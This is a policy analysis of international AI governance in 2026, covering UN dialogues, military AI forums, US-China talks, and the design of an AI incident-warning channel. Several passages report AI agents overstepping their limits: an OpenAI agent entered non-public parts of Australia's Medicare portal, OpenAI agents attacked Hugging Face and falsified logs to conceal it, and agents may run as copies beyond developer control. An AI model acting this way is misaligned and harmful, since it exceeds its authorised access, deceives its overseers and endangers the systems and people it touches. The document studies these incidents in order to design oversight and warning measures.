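The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging. AI has great promise, if countries weigh it against the risks and build real capacity. Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. Human rights, especially those of children, need protection throughout an AI system's life. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these points commits a state to warn, inform or consult another.

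The Global Dialogue on AI Governance produced a modest result, even for a first meeting. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation, in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, had urged the organizers not to let the session become two days of scripted national statements. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, examines the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention rights, dignity or freedom. Delegations also said very little about which forum should deal with AI as a danger to peace and security. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI in any case, as Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening.

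Costa Rica made one of the few proposals that officials could work on immediately. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate asked for shared terms, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reporting and multilingual evaluation methods before the next session. That session will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet mandated a later one.

The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke in Geneva about adoption and economic growth. Washington objects to global institutions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" central control of AI by international bodies, Axios (2025) reported. In September 2026 he told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's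 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Washington is probably more likely to accept a list of contacts or a common incident form than an agency.

France had called that Security Council meeting, the Council's first devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also proposed common tests and a system for reporting serious incidents. The companies, which would have to supply much of the information, were asking for measures that their own government had not endorsed at the meeting.

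Two days earlier, Finland and Norway had launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by 22 leaders. The leaders want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and perhaps a UN institution that would convene governments when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories.

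Britain would rather develop safety standards through the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he told Politico that he would leave the question open so that nobody rejects the idea merely for its link to the UN, the Greek site Enikos reports in *AI*. Countries on several continents support the call for global regulation, but they host few of the developers whose models it concerns.

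### Military forums

Three forums deal with AI in the armed forces. The oldest is the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States, China and Russia all take part, and the group works by consensus. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding and apply only to autonomous weapons. Its current task is to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026.

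Diplomats in this group disagree about what confidence-building measures are for. Puscas found support for such measures among states with very different aims. The Non-Aligned Movement and Pakistan insist that the measures must not replace a binding treaty. Türkiye would give them priority and proceed step by step. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not adequately achieve what these measures do, but added that they would not rule out a treaty later. Colleagues may therefore suspect that a delegate who proposes an incident hotline here is trying to avoid a ban. The delegate could reduce that suspicion by stating in the proposal that it does not prejudge the treaty question.

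The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were held in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. They produce non-binding statements of principle. The United States and China both endorsed the first statement. China declined to endorse the second, and both countries declined to endorse the third, which 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

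The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, test systems thoroughly, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration gives allies a common standard but little basis for predicting what a Chinese or Russian commander will do.

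At the UNIDIR workshop, delegates scored possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and again for likely impact:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses, for instance in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
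| Working-level exchanges between national experts on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international mechanism for exchanges on safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The delegates found a national strategy easiest to accept but expected limits on dangerous uses to achieve more. Talks between armed forces did well on both acceptability and expected effect, and they need no new institution. The differences are small, however, and Puscas warns that the delegates do not represent all states.

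### What unofficial dialogue adds

The usual precedent for trying out ideas unofficially is Pugwash, a series of conferences that brought together scientists from East and West starting in 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits it with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety apply the same method to Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. They first met in England in 2023. At their third meeting, in Venice in 2024, they agreed on three proposals:

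- States should create an international body that brings together their AI safety authorities and, at a minimum, has them register models and set tripwires.
- Developers should show their own governments that a system will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself without human approval. Tougher requirements would apply once a model reached an early-warning threshold, meaning a level of ability close to a red line.
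- Governments, companies and philanthropists should pay for independent research on safety and verification, eventually at a third of the level of AI research and development.

Gardels called this a historic consensus, but he co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting. Governments have since taken up some of the ideas. The leaders' call of September 2026 includes testing before release, independent evaluators and an institution that responds to capability thresholds. Bengio, who was in Venice, now co-chairs the UN panel and has argued for shared incident reporting before the Security Council. Unofficial proposals probably reach governments this way, through people who later advise them, but this is hard to prove because many other experts were proposing the same things. The most expensive proposal was funding for safety research, and no government provides it on anything like the scale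 the scientists asked for.

Proposals also fail when they do not reach the right officials. At AI Safety Connect, a forum held beside the General Assembly in September 2025, the panellists included policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India and staff of AI safety institutes from Canada and China. Axios noted that no US officials spoke. Participants may also mean different things by "safety". Communications of the ACM describes a discussion there in which the head of an American industry body talked about biological and cyber hazards, while an executive of the Chinese cloud company UCloud said that her customers worried most about leaks of private data. A dialogue that reveals such differences early can spare diplomats some confusion, but each side needs a participant who will report to a ministry afterwards.

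### States without advanced developers

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Although Australia is a rich country and a close American ally, the records that would best explain the agent's actions belong to a company abroad. A poorer state might not notice a similar intrusion, and might have no one to contact if it did.

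Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards. He said the rise of agents had widened the gap and that open-source models offered a way to close it, according to a Chinese-language report, Wang and Chen's *International Community Calls for an Inclusive AI Governance System* (2026). Open models let a ministry run its own tests without a foreign company's permission, but they also let anyone else run copies beyond the developer's control.

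This helps explain a split in the written submissions before Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The two aims overlap, though, because a government without evaluators cannot judge whether a warning is serious or a system card is credible. Delegates at the UNIDIR workshop also argued that training would help states carry out confidence-building measures. But meetings about access to AI could leave no time to discuss incidents. EJIL: Talk! describes universal access as the only common theme in Geneva that could produce commitments.

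States in this position have some bargaining power as customers, but it is limited. Brookings reports that many Pax Silica signatories want assurances of continued access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A government that fears losing access is unlikely to press hard for a developer's logs. It is safer for governments to ask as a group, and a request for prompt notice when an agent has entered a country's networks is modest enough for a large group to support.

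### Matching the forum to the measure

A warning system should start between the United States and China. Speed and privacy matter most when an agent has broken into a foreign network, and a misunderstanding between these two governments would be the most dangerous. They announced an incident channel in September 2026, but it would not help the analysts in the earlier hospital example if the hospital were in Kenya. Each of the two governments should therefore name a contact for all other countries, and the UN could keep the list, as it already does for cyber incidents. This would not require states to agree on who governs AI.

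**A shared test method** is best developed first by a small group of AI safety institutes that trust each other enough to handle unreleased models and sensitive results. A universal forum would be poorly suited to settling technical details, such as how many attempts a model gets at a task. The institutes can publish the method while withholding dangerous results. Chinese institutes could then run the same tests on Chinese models, and the Global Dialogue could help with translation and training, which is close to what Costa Rica asked for.

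**A norm on military use** needs a wider forum. It contains no secrets, so candour matters less than whether the states with the strongest forces accept it. REAIM is convenient for drafting one, but a text without the United States and China would leave out the two armed forces whose conduct most worries other states. The UN expert group includes both countries and Russia, but any of them can block a text there. It would be better for the major powers to agree on one narrow rule among themselves, then bring it to the UN for others to join. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took the first step in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A UN text on the same point would let Russia and the other nuclear-armed states join them, and would make it more awkward for a later American or Chinese leader to abandon the commitment.

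## Holding talks between rivals: the United States and China

Biden and Xi first agreed that their governments should talk about AI a year before they issued their statement on nuclear weapons. In between, officials held one round of talks, which produced no agreement. The talks then lapsed until 2026, when Donald Trump's administration and China agreed on a standing dialogue and an incident channel, which the two governments would use to warn each other of AI incidents and ask about them.

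### Woodside and Geneva

The two presidents met on 15 November 2023 at a country estate in Woodside, California. They met mainly to repair relations after the balloon affair, and they restored military contacts that China had cut in August 2022 over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. They also agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. They did not settle who would attend or what the talks would cover, and officials needed six months to arrange the first meeting.

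American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. American officials had said before the meeting that their policies for protecting US technology were not up for negotiation. US delegates later said that they came to discuss technical risks and that the Chinese side turned the talks to export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

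The Chinese government's account partly supports them, because it included a stern protest against American restrictions. But Chinese officials would probably deny that anyone had changed the subject. They saw the restrictions as the American AI policy that mattered most, and thought a dialogue that excluded the controls would have followed an American agenda. The US account included a complaint about China's misuse of AI. Both governments called the exchange constructive, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

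### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included the leaders' statement on human control of nuclear weapons in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. In July 2024, China had also suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

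The two leaders could therefore agree on a single sentence while their officials were making no progress. They gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The sentence also required no disclosure and had nothing to do with chips.

The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that inform that decision. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI system and orders a launch would not violate it. It also does not cover conventional weapons, on which the two leaders agreed only that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Still, each government published the commitment in its own name, so officials on either side can cite it to the other.

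### The revival of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trust was low at the time. In a White House memo, Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). The US government had also sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would soon lead the talks, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

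Observers in each country explained the talks in a way that flattered their own side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead allowed him to approve the discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing that lead. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July gave both governments a more practical reason to talk, though there is no direct evidence that it influenced either one.

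The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American one with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

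### The September texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are so alike that officials must have worked on the wording jointly. They differ in a few places:

| | White House | Chinese State Council and foreign ministry |
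|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

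The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but continued to write "AI". Letting each side use its own term was a sensible way to get through a summit, but the rules for an incident channel will need one definition in both languages. Otherwise, an official could claim that a troublesome coding agent was not super intelligence and that no one had to report it.

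The missing definition of an incident matters more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese list, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), also includes a less noticed promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The passage does not mention AI, but such a memorandum would be a natural place for rules on military AI.

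### Whether the dialogue has met

The two governments have held one session of the dialogue, if the AI discussion in New York counts. Chinese state television reported on 24 September that the commerce ministry had called it the first dialogue on AI, and both governments' texts refer to the "next" exchange. Others treated the first meeting as still to come. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* said the inaugural talks were expected in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, according to a report carried by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

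These accounts name only Bessent, Greer and He as participants in the September exchange, and all three deal with trade or finance. The two governments then set the next session for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Their teams were preparing it within the existing trade consultations and were still settling the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the session went ahead.

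At the start of December, the G20 summit in Miami was still to come, on 14 and 15 December. Trump had told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to AiF's *Trump Says Xi Jinping Will Attend the G20 Summit in Miami* (2026). AI will compete for time there with unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The US government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress in Miami is more likely to come from a private meeting between the two presidents than from the summit's declaration.

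### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. This programme was more detailed than the September texts, but it came from only one of the two governments.

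Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

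The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent went further on CNBC, where he counted an understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

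Bessent also described this understanding in three quite different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, this would cover a warship's automatic defence against an incoming missile. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An armed force could satisfy the last version by having one general approve a campaign at the start, even if AI chose every target afterwards.

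Xi may well have agreed to something like this at the meeting. His call for human control is consistent with it, and a Chinese leader has little reason to contradict a guest over a television interview. But a Chinese officer could not find the rule in any published document, and an American officer would not know which version applied. The 2024 nuclear understanding is therefore much stronger evidence of what China has accepted.

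Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. He worried that commanders under wartime pressure would rely on machine recommendations unless someone defined which decisions humans must make. He added that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. A working group of officers could write such scenarios without revealing their own systems, then use them to judge which version of the rule they need.

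Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three could have extended the 2024 nuclear statement to Russia, but WGCU reported only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

### What each government wants

The American government wants a bilateral arrangement for dangerous events. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The government also wants to keep its lead in AI. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. The government wants the talks to stay small, in line with its objection to global governance of AI.

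China's government wants the talks to contribute to global governance of AI. Guo called them an important pathway towards it and wants the UN at its centre. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

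*What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, describes Beijing's aims in more practical terms. It cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that the two sides had very little time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. The first was a common grading of risks, since the governments cannot coordinate if they disagree about what counts as severe. The second was rules for reporting incidents, including what happens when a government fails to report one. The third was a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI.

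The first two items are close to what Bessent described, and officials could start on them immediately. The third raises suspicions on both sides. American officials fear that a technical dialogue will become the basis for a global regime, while Chinese commentators expect Washington to keep tightening its controls on their industry whatever happens in the talks. A sentence stating that the dialogue does not prejudge UN negotiations or national policy would not remove these suspicions, but it would let both delegations work on definitions without conceding the larger argument.

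### Chip controls

The United States has tightened its chip controls close to the dates of most of the leaders' meetings on AI. The Biden administration expanded them a month before Woodside and again two weeks after Lima. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced another rule, which took effect on the day the presidents met. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

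China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. But Xi received Trump warmly, and the Chinese readout did not mention chips. New controls evidently do not stop the leaders from meeting or endorsing talks. As in Geneva, they are more likely to affect working-level talks, where officials have to decide what to tell each other.

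Suppose a Chinese institute tests a model's ability to break into computer networks and shares the results. If the model does well, American officials may cite the results as a reason to tighten export controls. If it does poorly, they may conclude that the controls are working. Either way, the institute has strengthened the case for a policy its government opposes, so it has good reason to share its methods but not its results.

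Trump's own statements also make it harder to keep chips out of the talks, because a Chinese negotiator who hears that the policy may change has reason to raise it at each meeting. Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. After Shenzhen he said he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Bessent said the H200, a less powerful Nvidia chip, was still the best China could buy under licence and that Chinese customers were ordering few of them.

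Negotiators should keep the channel for AI incident warnings separate from the dispute over chips. Offering China chips in return for cooperation on safety would give it something it wants, but it would also tie the warnings to the most contested part of the trade relationship. If Washington later withdrew the chips, Beijing could stop responding on the channel.

### What the relationship can bear

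Specialists from both countries expect modest results. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that engagement could limit risks and test commitments but not resolve the core conflicts. Experts at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework and called long-term prospects for cooperation promising (Fudan University, 2026). Their colleague Wu Xinbo told the Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

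Others doubt that Beijing wants results at all. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, said that the summits had served Xi's goal of "dragging things out", according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The evidence so far fits this view, but it also fits a more innocent explanation, since officials need time to agree on definitions and the September text was only two months old when the leaders met in Shenzhen. Proposing something specific and easy to accept, such as a definition of an incident, would help to show which explanation is right, because a government that wanted a working channel would have little reason to refuse.

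### Choices for the next round

**Who leads.** Bessent and He have access to their presidents and meet often for other reasons, an advantage over the officials who met in Geneva. But they also bargain over tariffs, so either could use the AI talks as leverage on other issues, and a collapse of the trade truce could end the dialogue too. It would be better if they opened the dialogue and settled disputes, while a standing group of technical officials met between their sessions on its own fixed dates. The armed forces should handle promises about military AI, because a Treasury secretary cannot give orders to commanders.

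Announcing in 2024 that export controls were off the agenda did not keep them out of the talks. The delegations could instead name a trade meeting at which China can raise them, and let each side briefly state its objection at the start of the AI talks. Each side has to leave out something it wants to discuss. Asia Times expected protecting intellectual property to be near the top of the American agenda in September, and American delegates who want to leave out chips should also take their complaints about stolen models elsewhere. The 1972 naval agreement likewise left out submarines.

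Each session should end with a short text that the delegations have compared in both languages. It should contain the agreed definitions, the tasks each side has accepted, and the date of the next meeting. It need not be a joint statement, as the September lists show. For a promise about military AI, the text has to specify which decisions need a human and how late a human must still be able to stop the action. Whether outsiders could check such a promise is a separate problem. If the leaders cannot agree on a sentence, their officials should describe the point as discussed, not agreed.

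**Signs that the talks are empty.** A vague first communiqué is normal, so a single one proves little. Several of the following over two or three rounds would be more worrying:

- The governments announce the same result again. They agreed to hold a dialogue in May and to establish one in September, so a third such announcement would be a bad sign.
- Only one government describes an agreement, and the other neither confirms it nor publishes anything similar.
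- The delegations include no one who tests models or investigates incidents.
- No one will say when the next session is or who will attend. The two governments' Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced this within a week.
- Work stops whenever the leaders are not about to meet.

The dialogue already showed some of these signs at the end of November 2026. It had also produced two nearly identical texts and a date for its next session, which is more than the Geneva talks achieved.

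## Setting up a channel for incident warnings

Two months after Trump and Xi agreed to create an incident channel, their governments still had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Experts have proposed answers to most of these questions. The dates of two incidents from the summer of 2026 help to test the proposals because they show how long it took before anyone could have sent a warning.

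### Where the time went in two incidents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the model entered non-public parts of the service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The company learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

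OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out, and between 10 and 40 more to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out. Neither delay arose between governments, and the US government could have passed on a warning only if OpenAI had told it something. A channel could have helped if Australia had sent the first message. If Australian officials had noticed odd activity on the portal in June, they could have asked the US government whether an American developer was running a test, and OpenAI would have had a reason to search its records two months earlier.

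The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. It therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to get a reliable answer about who was behind it. Both companies are American, but if Hugging Face had been Chinese, Chinese officials could have spent that time wondering whether the US government was responsible.

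In that case a channel might have saved several days. If Beijing had asked on 13 July, American officials could have checked with the few companies able to run agents on that scale. At best the answer would have come seven days earlier, or four if Beijing had waited until 16 July. OpenAI would still have had to search its records, and according to VOA, the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

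| Interval | Length | Where the delay lay | What a channel could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare: access to discovery | 44–74 days | Inside OpenAI | Carried an Australian question, if Australia had noticed the access |
| Medicare: discovery to notice | 10–40 days | Inside OpenAI | Passed on a warning, if OpenAI had told Washington sooner |
| Hugging Face: start of attack to disclosure | 5 days | At both companies | Carried a question as soon as the victim found the attack |
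| Hugging Face: disclosure to tracing | 4 days | Inside OpenAI | Sent developers a direct question on the first day |

So most of the time was lost inside the company. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by IAPS researchers Karson and Koh, agrees that these systems are underdeveloped in both countries, but recommends starting on the channel now because setting one up takes time and the risks are growing quickly.

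The two cases support Triolo on where the delays are, but Karson and Koh have the better argument about what to do first. Even without a reporting law, governments can use a channel to ask each other questions, and a government that repeatedly has to answer "we don't know" will learn how little its companies tell it.

### What counts as an incident

Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. Their examples include the theft of model weights by criminals and a compromised system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

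Participants in the 2023 workshop did not settle which model behaviours and misuses should qualify, but they suggested separating dangerous new capabilities from large-scale misuse, as Shoker and colleagues record. The distinction is useful for a warning channel. If a company finds in testing that its model can help design a pathogen, nothing has happened that a foreign government could mistake for an attack, and a warning would mainly reveal to a rival what the model can do, so such findings belong in slower exchanges between evaluators.

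It is harder to decide whether the channel should cover deliberate attacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Karson and Koh would include attacks by non-state groups but handle clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms. On the first day, however, nobody may know whether a state was responsible. An unexplained attack could stay in the channel until one government formally accuses the other.

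The definition should also not depend on intent. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Kimmel argues that the 2015 promise on commercial hacking was unenforceable because it depended on the thief's intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge. Officials can more easily agree on whether an agent entered a network without permission.

### The threshold for notifying

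Not every incident deserves a call to a rival government. Experts and officials have suggested quite different thresholds, and they would have produced different results in the summer's two cases (again supposing that Hugging Face were a foreign platform):

| Proposed trigger | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Agent shuts down a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
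| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan, Brookings) | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| A national security event (US proposal of September 2026) | Arguable | Arguable | Probably |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | No | Arguable | Yes |

The third trigger comes from Bessent's proposal to Chinese officials in New York, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This trigger leaves the most to the sender's discretion, since each government decides what threatens its national security. That probably makes it easy to agree to, but a government that didn't want to send a warning could nearly always justify withholding it.

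A threshold based on harm keeps the number of warnings down. But harm is often the last fact to be established, and officials who wait for it may warn too late. Unauthorized access can usually be established sooner. However, a threshold based on access would produce many warnings about trivial intrusions as AI agents become common, and a duty officer who receives forty notices a week will stop reading them carefully.

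Two speeds would deal with much of this. The sender would warn at once in any of these situations:

- an agent is still active in the other country's systems
- it has disrupted an essential service
- copies of it are running outside the developer's control
- the intrusion is large enough for the other government to take it for an attack

Any other unauthorized access would go into a routine written notice within a week. Under this rule, the Medicare access would have been classed as routine and the Hugging Face attack as urgent. Karson and Koh also favour tiers, but they propose three.

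The rule must also specify which government sends the notice. In October 2026, a group of cyber researchers with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent said its review found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026). If one company builds a model and another runs it, the second company's government should send the notice, because that company can stop the agent and has the logs.

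### How soon to send it

The military telephone line between Washington and Beijing needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Karson and Koh give this as one reason for a separate channel. An AI agent can enter many networks in that time. But a short deadline for warnings achieves little unless the parties agree on when it begins.

If the deadline runs from the incident itself, a government can miss it without knowing that anything is wrong, as the United States would have done in June. A government can honestly promise only a deadline that runs from when it learns of the incident, although this does not count the company's delay in reporting. It could promise to send urgent warnings within, say, six hours of learning of an incident, and each notice could also state when the company found out. Over time, the notices would show how long companies were taking to report incidents.

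Waiting to send a warning until the cause is known lowers the risk of an embarrassing correction, and the company's lawyers will usually prefer it, but in the Hugging Face case it would have meant silence until 20 July. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An early message cannot prove that the activity is not a deliberate attack, but the sender can include a claim that the recipient can test within hours, such as when the activity will stop.

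Early messages will sometimes be wrong, and a government that has been ridiculed for correcting one will wait longer before sending the next. The parties should therefore agree in advance that a first notice is provisional and that the sender can correct it without apology.

### What the first message contains

Karson and Koh would limit the channel to factual, technical information about the incident. They suggest a standard template that draws on the OECD's common reporting framework, the public AI Incident Database and a harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These are good sources of shared terms, but the first notice should be much shorter than a full incident report because a tired official may have to write it at night with most of the facts missing.

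A first notice for the hospital case might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Number and time** | Notice 7, first version, urgent. Sent 4 March, 06:40 UTC. |
| **What happened** | An AI agent that a company in our country was testing entered the network of a hospital in yours. First known entry: 3 March, 22:15 UTC. The company found out on 4 March at 04:30 UTC. |
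| **Current state** | The company stopped all the copies it controls at 05:50 UTC. You should see no activity from the addresses in the annex after that time. |
| **Government involvement** | We have found no sign that any of our government bodies ordered this access or knew of it beforehand. |
| **Not yet known** | How the agent got in, whether it copied or changed records, and whether anyone else is running copies. |
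| **Request and next message** | Please preserve your logs and tell us if the activity continues. We will write again by 12:40 UTC, even if we have nothing new. |

The hospital's analysts can check the entry on the current state, much as the Soviet fleet could watch where Johnson's aircraft went after his message about the Liberty. If the activity continues after 05:50, either the company has lost control of some copies or the notice is false, and both governments need to know quickly.

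The line on government involvement is open to dispute. Karson and Koh say the channel is not a venue for attribution, and they have a point, since an argument about who attacked whom could wreck the channel. But the recipient will most want to know whether the sender's government was involved. The sender can state its own government's role without accusing anyone else, and if that statement later proves false, the sender's future notices will lose most of their value.

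### Who staffs each end

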